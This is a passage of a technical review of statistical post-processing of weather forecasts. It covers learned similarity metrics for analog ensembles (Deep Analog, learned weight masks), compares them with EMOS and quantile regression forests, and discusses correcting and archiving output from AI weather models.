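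The network learns from triplets, each consisting of a target forecast F, a "positive" forecast P that should be similar to it and a "negative" forecast N that should be less similar. If E(F) is the feature list for F, the loss for one triplet is:

loss = ‖E(F) − E(P)‖ − ‖E(F) − E(N)‖ + α

The first term is the distance from the target to the positive forecast, the second is the distance to the negative one, and α is a margin. If the distances are 0.9 and 1.4 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. Training might change the distances to 0.4 and 1.6, which gives a loss of −0.2. The usual version of this loss replaces negative values with 0, so that training concentrates on triplets the network still gets wrong. The formula in the paper leaves out this step, but without it the margin has no effect, because adding a constant to the loss does not change how training adjusts the network.

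### Reverse analogs

Someone has to decide which forecasts count as positive. Labelling them with the 2011 metric would only teach the network to imitate that metric. Hu and colleagues therefore label forecasts by what happened afterwards, a procedure they call the reverse analog:

1. Take a past forecast and its observation.
2. Find the past observations closest in value to that observation, for the same place and lead time.
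3. Look up the forecasts that belong to them. These are the candidates for P.
4. Choose one of them as P and one of the remaining forecasts as N.

Suppose the model forecast 7 m/s on one day and 9 m/s on another, and the station measured about 5 m/s both times. The ordinary metric would rate the two forecasts as different because their wind speeds differ. The reverse analog labels them as similar, so training pushes the network to find what they have in common. This might be a layer of warm air above the station that slows the wind at the ground in reality but not in the model.

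The choice of P and N is partly random, with closer matches more likely to be chosen. Always choosing the most and least similar cases would train the network only on easy comparisons, such as a sunny day against a hurricane, so it would not learn smaller distinctions.

Some labels are wrong because two days can have the same wind by coincidence. A well-forecast breeze and a forecast storm that failed to arrive may both result in 5 m/s winds. Hu and colleagues argue that searching one place and lead time at a time controls for terrain and time of day, and that the random choice keeps the network from fitting every small difference. With enough triplets, coincidences that do not recur also give the network no consistent pattern to learn.

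### Results at one station

The first test used data from a radiation and weather station about 10 km from Penn State's main campus. The archive covered 2011 to 2018, the test year was 2019, and each ensemble had 11 members. Hu and colleagues trained one network for wind speed and another for sunlight. They compared Deep Analog with two versions of the ordinary analog ensemble. One used five predictors chosen from earlier studies, with weights from an exhaustive search, and the other used all 227 predictors with equal weights.

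Deep Analog had the lowest root-mean-square error and CRPS at most lead times for both wind and sunlight. Its CRPS was significantly better than that of the 227-predictor version for most of the first 24 hours, but the paper reports no significance test against the tuned version, which was the stronger competitor.

The 2021 preprint by Hu and colleagues gives the average bias of the wind forecasts:

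| Method | Mean wind bias (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 227 predictors, equal weights | −0.271 |
| Five predictors, tuned weights | −0.260 |
| Deep Analog | 0.080 |

The two ordinary versions of the analog ensemble had almost the same bias despite very different predictors and weights. This suggests a common cause, such as a change in the NAM during the eight years of the archive or a windier test year. Deep Analog largely avoided the bias, and its rank histogram for wind was almost flat.

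The network improved the centre of the ensemble more than the estimate of uncertainty. Among the forecasts with the largest spread, it had smaller errors than the tuned version but about the same spread, which was already too large. One possible reason is that the training labels depend only on how close the observed values are, so the network is not directly trained to distinguish a fairly certain forecast of 7 m/s from an uncertain one.

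Hu and colleagues also grouped the test cases by the size of the NAM's error. Both analog methods improved on the NAM in almost every group, and Deep Analog improved on it more than the other method did where the NAM's errors were largest. In the group with the smallest errors, neither method beat the NAM. They conclude that post-processing may reduce accuracy when the model's forecast is already good.

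That result comes partly from how the cases were grouped. The first group contains cases where the NAM happened to be almost exactly right, so any forecast that differs from it will tend to be worse. In the last group the NAM was badly wrong, so almost any move towards an ordinary value helps. A forecaster can't sort tomorrow's forecast into these groups, because its error is not yet known. Comparing Deep Analog with the ordinary analog ensemble within each group is fairer, because neither method's errors were used to define the groups.

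On 17 September 2019, the tuned analog ensemble underestimated sunlight around noon by about 180 W/m², while Deep Analog followed the measurements closely. Hu and colleagues picked that day partly because the analog ensemble had failed, so it does not show typical performance. For 8 August, a day of passing clouds, they compared Deep Analog's choices with the 11 past forecasts whose observations were closest to what happened. These ideal analogs were closer to the current forecast in the features learned by Deep Analog's network than in the original variables, but Deep Analog selected none of them.

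### Why 227 equal weights fail

The 227-predictor experiment tests whether more information alone gives better analogs. For wind at the station, the equally weighted version was about as inaccurate as the uncorrected NAM from the second day on. In a second test, on 1,225 grid cells covering Pennsylvania, it was worse than the NAM for all three predictands. The table shows the root-mean-square error for afternoons in 2019, measured against the NAM's analyses.

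| Method | Sunlight (W/m²) | Surface wind (m/s) | Wind at 80 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected NAM | 158.0 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| 227 predictors, equal weights | 162.4 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Five predictors, tuned weights | 133.7 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Deep Analog, trained at 1 grid cell | 136.6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Deep Analog, trained at 100 grid cells | 130.3 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Deep Analog, several networks, 408 grid cells | – | 0.70 | 0.95 |

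When all 227 variables have equal weight, the forecast surface wind accounts for only 0.4% of the total. The search then selects days that resemble today overall but may have different surface winds. Deep Analog uses the same variables and does much better, so the gain comes from learning how much each one matters.

A network trained at a single grid cell did not transfer well. It was worse than the tuned analog ensemble for all three predictands, and slightly worse than the NAM for surface wind. Training on 100 cells spread evenly over the state solved this. The network's errors were then lower than those of the tuned analog ensemble by 2.5% for sunlight, 9% for surface wind and 7% for wind at 80 m. Training separate networks for areas with different average winds took more computing and did not reduce errors further.

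The wind scores include only cases with winds above 4 m/s. If that limit applies to the observed wind, it favours whichever method forecasts more wind. At the station, Deep Analog's bias was slightly positive and the tuned version's was negative, so the selection of cases could account for part of the 9%.

Hu and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search for 227 weights would take about 10¹⁰⁰ years, whereas training the network takes less than two hours. They extrapolated the search time from a curve measured with up to seven predictors, and it is far too high. Dividing a total weight of 1 among 227 predictors in steps of 0.1 gives about 10¹⁷ combinations. Testing them at one second each would still be impractical, taking about four billion years.

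Stepwise selection, which the British Columbia researchers used, avoids an exhaustive search and could choose three predictors from 227 in about 10,000 tests. The Pennsylvania comparison didn't include a version with predictors chosen this way, so it is unclear how much of Deep Analog's advantage over the tuned version comes from the network and how much from better predictors than the five that Hu and colleagues chose in advance.

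### Model upgrades and longer archives

Deep Analog might also cope better with upgrades to the weather model, because training can make it treat forecasts from different model versions as similar if similar weather followed them. To test this, Hu and colleagues searched the last one, two, four or eight years of the archive for the station, a period when the NAM had minor updates every few months. The tuned analog ensemble improved with up to four years of forecasts and became slightly worse with eight, while Deep Analog kept improving.

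The 227-predictor version also kept improving, although it has no training that could adapt it to upgrades. Another possible explanation is that a search comparing many features needs more cases to find close matches, so it gains more from a long archive whether or not the model has changed. The differences were also small, as the preprint acknowledges, and come from one station and a few hours around midday. The experiment supports using longer archives with Deep Analog but does not prove that the method tolerates upgrades.

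Fanfarillo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about their own network. They consider the ordinary analog ensemble fairly insensitive to model changes and their generator much more sensitive, because it has to learn several distributions at once when its training forecasts come from different model versions. The two views are compatible because the generator has to reproduce the mixture it was trained on, while Deep Analog only ranks past cases and can favour the more relevant ones.

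### Adding the surrounding weather

Both networks compare forecasts at one grid point. In a follow-up, *Spatio-Temporal Deep Analogs*, Hu, Cervone and colleagues (2021) gave the network a map of the area around the station. This version adds convolutional layers, as in the British Columbia rain method, and produces 120 features. They tested its sunlight forecasts at the same station from January 2018 to October 2019, with 21 ensemble members and an archive from 2015 to 2017.

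The network with maps had smaller errors than both the ordinary analog ensemble and Deep Analog without maps. Adding forecasts from neighbouring points to the ordinary metric did not use the same information effectively. This is probably because the ordinary metric treats a band of cloud 30 km further west than in a past forecast as a mismatch at many individual points, while a convolutional filter can recognize it as the same band.

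The error of the network with maps also grew more slowly than that of the other methods when the analogs came from grid points farther away. This could help with forecasting rare weather, where adding cases from similar places enlarges a small archive.

### Learned weight maps for long-range forecasts

Over the next month or two, the initial state of the atmosphere no longer determines the weather, and useful signals may come from distant oceans. In *AI-informed model-analogs* (2025), Landsberg, Newman and Barnes match maps of the present state, as Lorenz did, but search climate model simulations instead of the historical record. The forecast is what happened next in the best-matching simulations. Training determines which regions of the globe matter for the match.

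Training produces a mask, a map with one weight for each grid point. The program multiplies the maps of two states by the mask and calculates the mean squared difference between them. It then multiplies this number by a single non-negative scaling factor to predict how much the two states will differ in the target region one or two months later. Training adjusts the mask until the predicted differences match the real ones. The weights must average 1, so raising the weight of one area lowers that of others. Because the weights are applied before squaring, a grid point with a weight of 2 counts four times as much as one with a weight of 1.

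The network never chooses an analog during training. According to slides from the Krell Institute on an earlier version of the method, training the network directly to find the best analogs is difficult. One reason is that a small change in the weights usually leaves the selected analogs the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The predicted difference, by contrast, changes smoothly with every weight.

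The simulations were 33 runs of one climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. Nineteen runs formed the library searched for analogs, and the other 14 supplied cases for training, validation and testing. Landsberg and colleagues also tested the mask on the ERA5 reanalysis from 1940 to 2024. They compared it with climatology, persistence, matching over the whole globe and matching only in the target region.

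The mask beat all of these at forecasting summer temperatures in the midwestern United States one month ahead. Its CRPS skill was 5% higher in the climate model and 48% higher in the reanalysis. The 48% comes from a smaller test, with about 250 summer months compared with about 1,500 in the simulations. Skill over climatology was also modest, so a small absolute gain could be a large percentage. For example, a rise in a skill score from 0.04 to 0.06 is a gain of 50%. The mask's advantage over the other analog methods was larger when the forecast was for unusual temperatures, a condition forecasters can identify in advance.

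The gain in Brier skill for winter winds over the North Atlantic was 19% in the climate model and 13% in the reanalysis. For these forecasts, the mask covered surface temperature and upper-level wind. Landsberg and colleagues set parts of it to zero to see which areas mattered. Removing ocean temperatures or the whole Northern Hemisphere reduced the skill most, while removing only the smallest weights improved it slightly. The areas with the highest weights included the part of the tropical Pacific where El Niño develops, which is known to influence North Atlantic weather.

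The mask is easier to inspect than Deep Analog's 20 features, because it can be plotted as a map to check whether the areas it weights most heavily make physical sense. But its weights are the same in every situation, so it cannot give ocean temperatures more influence in an El Niño winter than in an ordinary one. The mask also inherits errors from the climate model. If the model places a link between the Pacific and the Atlantic too far north, the mask will too.

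### Similar maps and past errors

Some newer tools use learned features to find similar weather for purposes other than forecasting. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) describes a data exploration system that lets researchers search for similar atmospheric states and compare several sets of learned features on the same data. *WxC-Bench* (2024), a collection of test tasks for machine learning in weather and climate, includes a search for similar weather maps. It limits each search to part of the globe, for the same reason that van den Dool did.

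Features that describe a map well are not necessarily good for post-processing. Two maps can look alike even if the model's wind forecast at a particular station was good in one case and poor in the other. Hu and colleagues similarly note that autoencoders learn to compress a forecast without guidance about which details affect the observation. They suggest this is one reason Deep Analog beat the ordinary analog ensemble while the network by Fanfarillo and colleagues did not. The two experiments used different data, test periods and inputs, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

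The most recent generative method uses an archive again. Miralles starts each ensemble member from the error map of a similar past date and has a network adjust it, whereas Fanfarillo and colleagues started from random numbers. Excluding rainfall, the archive holds 6.5 million numbers for each of 1,000 dates, or about 26 GB at 4 bytes per number. Training takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and each member then takes about 12 seconds to generate. Because the archive is separate from the networks, Miralles could run them over France without retraining by supplying French terrain data and error maps.

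### What forecasters lose

Each member of an ordinary analog ensemble comes from a known date, so if one is a surprising 18 m/s, the forecaster can examine that day's weather map and check whether the sensor was faulty. A generated member has no date, so the forecaster can't check it this way. If the training data included a faulty reading, it slightly changed the network's weights, and nobody can find and remove its effect afterwards.

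Deep Analog still identifies the past dates behind a forecast. The program that accompanies *Spatio-Temporal Deep Analogs* lists the 21 dates and draws their maps next to the current one, but it is harder to tell why the network chose them. With the ordinary metric, a forecaster can see that a date matched well in wind and poorly in temperature, but a match in the network's seventh feature has no such meaning.

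Networks also need training, which an analog ensemble with fixed weights does not. Such an ensemble can add yesterday's forecast and observation to its archive and use them as an analog today. Deep Analog can do this too, because the trained network can convert a new forecast into features at once, although the metric doesn't learn from the new case. The generator doesn't learn from a new storm until someone trains it further. Fanfarillo and colleagues note that further training is possible if the user has kept the encoder, and worthwhile because a few extreme cases can change the distribution considerably.

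A learned similarity measure also requires choosing a network design. Hu and colleagues tried 3, 5, 20 and 50 features and one to three layers before settling on 20 features and three layers, and they needed a separate network for each predictand. Tuning the weights in the ordinary method is also a form of training, and those weights also depend on the predictand and the place, so the difference between the two methods is smaller than it seems.

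Neither approach has been shown to solve the problem of record weather. Deep Analog still builds its ensemble from stored observations, so it cannot forecast a wind stronger than any in the archive. The generator could produce one, but it would have to extrapolate beyond its training data, and a test on a single week in June provides little evidence of whether it does this well.

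## Comparison with other ways of correcting forecasts

The analog ensemble searches an archive for each new forecast. The main alternatives estimate the relationship between forecasts and observations in advance and store it as an equation, a set of decision trees or a neural network. The most common are EMOS, quantile regression forests and distributional neural networks.

### How the rivals build a distribution

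EMOS assumes that the weather follows a distribution of a known shape and uses regression to find its centre and width. The 2013 test used a variant based on logistic regression. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, use the more usual kind for wind speed. Their distribution is a bell curve cut off at zero, with:

μ = a + b² × ensemble mean

σ² = c² + d² × ensemble variance

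A program chooses a, b, c and d to minimize the CRPS over recent forecasts. In an invented example, a is 0.5, b² is 0.8, c² is 1 and d² is 1.5. An ensemble with a mean of 7 m/s and a variance of 1 gives a curve centred on 6.1 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s, and the chance of wind above 10 m/s is 0.7%. With a variance of 4, the standard deviation rises to 2.6 m/s and the chance to about 7%. EMOS can therefore give a probability for a wind speed the station has never measured.

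Fitting four coefficients takes little data. Kocsis and Baran fitted them separately for each station and lead time to the previous 60 days, so such a system needs only two months of new forecasts after a model upgrade. With 30 days, the fits became unstable for lead times beyond ten days. Even with 60, a single extreme wind could distort them, so Kocsis and Baran added a penalty on large coefficients. However, the user has to choose the right shape for the forecast distribution, which is difficult for rain because the distribution needs a spike at zero and a long upper tail. The basic version also applies the same correction whether or not the wind is coming over a ridge.

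A quantile regression forest assumes no particular shape for the forecast distribution. It consists of many decision trees, each grown from a random resample of the past cases. A tree splits the cases into two groups with a question, such as whether the forecast wind exceeds 8 m/s, then splits each group again. Each split uses the question that makes the observations within each group most alike. Suppose the observed winds on four past days were 2, 3, 8 and 9 m/s. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 37. A question that separates 2 and 3 from 8 and 9 reduces the total to 1, with deviations now measured from each group's own mean, while one that separates 2 and 8 from 3 and 9 reduces it only to 36.

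For a new forecast, the program follows the questions in each tree down to a final group of past cases and gives their observations a weight. The forecast distribution is:

P(y ≤ T) = Σ ωᵢ × I(yᵢ ≤ T)

Here yᵢ is a past observation, ωᵢ is its weight over all the trees, and I is 1 if yᵢ is at most T and 0 otherwise. If 21 cases have equal weights and the rest have zero, the formula gives the analog ensemble. Vannitsem and colleagues therefore treat the two methods as related. The forest, however, learns from the observations which predictors matter and rarely uses uninformative ones, so the user does not have to select or weight the predictors. It needs years of training data rather than weeks, and like the analog ensemble it cannot forecast a value above the largest in that data. To get around this limit, Taillardat and colleagues fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the forest's output.

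Like EMOS, a distributional neural network assumes a shape for the forecast distribution, but it calculates the centre and width with a network instead of two short equations. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) describes a small one for solar power. Its inputs are the 51 ensemble members, which pass through three layers of 15, 10 and 10 units. With its two outputs, the network has about 1,070 adjustable numbers, compared with four in EMOS. The result of training depends partly on the random starting values, and the researchers average the outputs of ten such networks.

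The larger number of parameters lets a network learn nonlinear relationships. It can also use many weather variables and details of the location, but it usually needs a long training archive. Kocsis and Baran left such networks out because they had only five months of data. According to *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison by Bülte and co-workers found no significant advantage for a distributional network over a simpler statistical method.

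### A clear defeat on French rainfall

EMOS and forests all scored better than the uncorrected ensemble in the French rainfall test, where every analog version scored worse. Taillardat and colleagues forecast six-hour rainfall totals 51 hours ahead, using the 35-member ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service, for 2012 to 2015.

| Method | CRPS (mm) | Compared with the raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|
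| Raw ensemble | 0.469 | – |
| Analogs, four predictors | 0.538 | 14.5% worse |
| Analogs, all predictors, equal weights | 0.528 | 12.4% worse |
| Analogs, weights from a random forest | 0.525 | 11.8% worse |
| EMOS, three different shapes | 0.422 to 0.429 | 8.6 to 10.0% better |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.421 | 10.3% better |
| Gradient forest | 0.413 | 11.9% better |
| Gradient forest with a fitted tail | 0.413 | 12.1% better |

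A gradient forest is a variant that splits the data into groups that differ in their high and low percentiles instead of their averages. The estimation error is up to 0.006 mm, so the ranking of EMOS and the forests is uncertain, but the gap of about 0.1 mm between them and the analogs is far too large to be chance.

The best EMOS version in the table used the same four predictors as the first analog version: a high-resolution run, the ensemble's unaltered control run, the ensemble mean and the share of members with rain. Its CRPS was 21% lower, so on this data set the regression made much better use of the same information. The testing procedure did not favour the forests, since Taillardat and colleagues withheld a whole month at a time when training them but only the day being forecast for EMOS and the analogs. Withholding a single day leaves the neighbouring days in the archive, which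 makes the results look better than they should.

The analog ensembles were reliable. On average, the observation fell close to the middle of the ensemble, and the ensemble's spread roughly matched its error. The raw ensemble forecast too much rain and had too little spread. However, the analogs had poorer resolution, meaning that they separated wet periods from dry ones less well than the raw ensemble did, and they were also weak for falls above 15 mm. For the heavy falls, the ordinary forest beat EMOS, which surprised Taillardat and colleagues, and the fitted tails improved the forecasts further.

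Taillardat and colleagues blame the short archive, which is a plausible cause. Hamill and Whitaker's analogs, which did as well as logistic regression for rain, had 2,184 candidates for each forecast, while four years supply only about 360 within 45 days of a given date. The 24-hour steps in the time window may also have hurt, since two thirds of the values that had to match were for other days. Whatever the cause, EMOS or a forest would be the better choice for a forecaster who has four years of data and wants to predict rain.

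### A large gain in the Sierra Nevada

*Enhancing Weeks 1-2 Forecasts of 2-m Temperature in the Sierra Nevada, California* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. The study applied the analog ensemble to reforecasts from the US global ensemble (GEFS) to predict daily temperature on a 4 km grid, 1 to 15 days ahead, during the April to July snowmelt season. In place of station observations, it used PRISM, a gridded data set that estimates temperature between stations from its relationship with elevation.

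Over the whole region, the root-mean-square error fell by up to 1 °C, a reduction of 60% from the raw ensemble's error one day ahead and 20% after 15 days. CW3E's *Improving Weeks 1-2 Temperature Forecasts in the Sierra Nevada Region* (2025), a notice from the research centre that led the study, also reports that the CRPS fell by 1.1 °C at all lead times. EMOS improved on the raw ensemble by less, especially in the first week, when its maps were noisier.

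The gains were far larger at 3,000 to 3,500 m. There the root-mean-square error fell by about 4 °C, the CRPS fell by about 4.5 °C, and the correlation with the observations rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Much of this improvement probably comes from correcting the height of the mountains in the model. A global model averages the heights of a crest and the valleys beside it within one grid square, so at the crest its ground is too low and its air too warm. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adjusts coarse forecasts to the true height of a site at a standard rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre. At that rate, ground that is 600 m too low produces an error of 3.9 °C, which is about the whole reduction in root-mean-square error.

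The correlation has the same explanation. CW3E plots spatial correlation, which measures how well the warm and cold places on the forecast map match those on the observed map. Within a 500 m band of elevation, the raw map mostly reflects the model's smoothed terrain. Each analog member is a past PRISM value from the same 4 km cell, so the analog map has cold and warm cells in the right places even when the analogs are poor. An average of past July maps would also score well, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the method predicts which days will be warm.

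The change in gain with lead time can be used to roughly separate the effect of terrain from that of weather. Suppose terrain causes a fixed local error of 1.5 °C, which is added to a weather error of 0.7 °C on day 1 and 3 °C on day 15. Removing the fixed error would cut the total error by 58% on day 1 but only 10% on day 15. With these invented figures, terrain accounts for nearly all of the reported gain on day 1 and about half of it on day 15. The rest may come from the ensemble mean moving towards climatology as the model loses skill, which lowers squared error.

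EMOS can also remove a fixed error, through the constant a in its equation, if each grid cell has its own fit. It did worse than the analogs, which suggests either that the analogs also provided some weather-dependent correction or that the EMOS fits were noisy and unstable. A raw forecast adjusted by 6.5 °C per kilometre would have been a useful third method to compare, because it corrects only for height. The source of the improvement matters less to a water manager, whose snowmelt model needs the right temperature at the right height either way. It matters more when choosing a method, because a height adjustment needs no archive.

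*AI-informed model-analogs*, the paper that describes the learned weight maps for long-range forecasts, includes a small comparison of a different kind of analog method with three operational models from the United States and Canada. The analogs had more skill than both Canadian models and less than the American one. For the 15% most extreme forecasts, they did worse than one of the Canadian models and better than the other two models. The American scores cover 1982 to 2010 and the Canadian ones 1990 to 2023, so the ranking is approximate.

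### AI weather models still need correction

All these methods start from the output of a weather model, and since 2025 that model may be a neural network. AI weather models are trained on decades of reanalysis to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they repeat this step to make longer forecasts. ECMWF reports that its AI ensemble, in operation since July 2025, is up to 20% better than its physics-based ensemble on some measures, including surface temperature.

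Kocsis and Baran compared wind speed forecasts from autumn 2025, made 1 to 15 days ahead, with observations from 9,246 weather stations worldwide. The raw AI ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics ensemble's, perhaps partly because its grid is coarser. Both raw ensembles were much too narrow, and both did worse than a simple climatology made of each station's last 50 observations.

After correction with EMOS or quantile regression, both models beat climatology significantly up to day 11, and the difference between them nearly vanished. With EMOS, the physics model was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. A large part of the original gap between the models therefore came from recurring errors that post-processing removes. The test lasted 79 days and included no northern winter or spring.

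Two other weather services found similar benefits:

- **Australia.** Trotta and colleagues fed ECMWF's single AI forecast into the Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system without changing any settings. At 569 stations from April to July 2024, the improvement was comparable to that for the physics models. AI forecasts tend to be smooth, because training rewards a guess near the middle of the possible outcomes, and the correction also restored realistic detail over mountains.
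- **United Kingdom.** Sop Nkuiate and colleagues applied EMOS to the AI ensemble's temperature forecasts and again found gains comparable to those for physics ensembles. Before correction, the Met Office's regional ensemble, which has a 2.2 km grid, was more accurate than the AI ensemble for the first four days. A weighted blend of the two beat either one.

Post-processing can also turn a single run into a probability forecast about as good as a full ensemble's, which was the original claim for the analog ensemble. In *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Biegert, Koster and Lerch (2026) applied a range of statistical and machine learning methods to single runs of AI and physics models. For some variables, the resulting forecasts beat ECMWF's ensemble up to a week ahead, though this depended on the model and the method.

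### Cheap runs and long archives

There appears to be no published analog ensemble built on an AI weather model, so the effect of such models on the method has to be inferred. Most directly, they reduce the computing time that the method can save. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, one AI forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. A 51-member ensemble therefore takes under an hour, and replacing it with one run and an archive search saves very little. The 2013 argument that a single run leaves enough computing power for a finer grid also doesn't apply, because ECMWF's single AI forecast and its AI ensemble use the same grid spacing. The argument still holds for regional physics models with a grid of a few kilometres, because their ensembles need a lot of computing power. The British results suggest that these models still give better local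 forecasts than AI models for the first few days.

The same speed makes archives quick to produce. In *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset*, Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make a 15-day forecast for every day from 1979 to 2024 on a 25 km grid. That is about 16,400 runs of one unchanged model, which would take a single graphics processor less than 12 days at a minute per run. A search within 45 days of the calendar date would give about 4,100 candidates for every forecast, nearly twice as many as Hamill and Whitaker had.

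GraphCast learned from the weather of most of those years. If it forecasts them better than new weather, the errors in the archive will be too small and the analog ensemble will be too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve and are 10% smaller in the training years than in new forecasts, observations would fall outside a 21-member ensemble about 12% of the time instead of 9%. The CRPS would rise by only about 0.3%, so a forecaster who checked nothing else would probably miss the problem.

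Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) accepts only real-time forecasts and years after training as fully independent tests. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that the wind errors of two AI models, including GraphCast, did not differ significantly between the training years and later years. That is reassuring for wind at those stations, but a test can easily miss a difference of a few percent.

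Using only the later years is safer but gives a shorter archive. CIRA and NOAA's *AI Weather Prediction (AIWP) Model Reforecasts* starts in October 2020 for two models and in January 2022 for GraphCast, to avoid the years used in training. With two runs a day, it now covers about six years for the first two models and five for GraphCast, longer than the archives in most tests of the analog ensemble. However, *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) had only two and a half independent years, too few to estimate the models' own climatology and remove their bias.

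AI models also change. ECMWF replaced the first version of its AI ensemble in May 2026, the same day it upgraded the physics model. The AI model takes its starting state from the physics system, and the old version gave worse forecasts when it started from the new system's data. ECMWF trained the replacement on data up to the end of 2024, so by December 2026 there were fewer than two years of data outside its training period. EMOS, with its 60-day training window, could adapt by mid-July 2026.

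A centre could rerun the new AI model over past decades within weeks, using less computing than any physics model would need. But runs for the earlier decades would have to start from a reanalysis, while today's forecast starts from the operational system. The two starting states contain different errors, and the mismatch would probably matter most in the first day or two, when the analog ensemble has usually done best.
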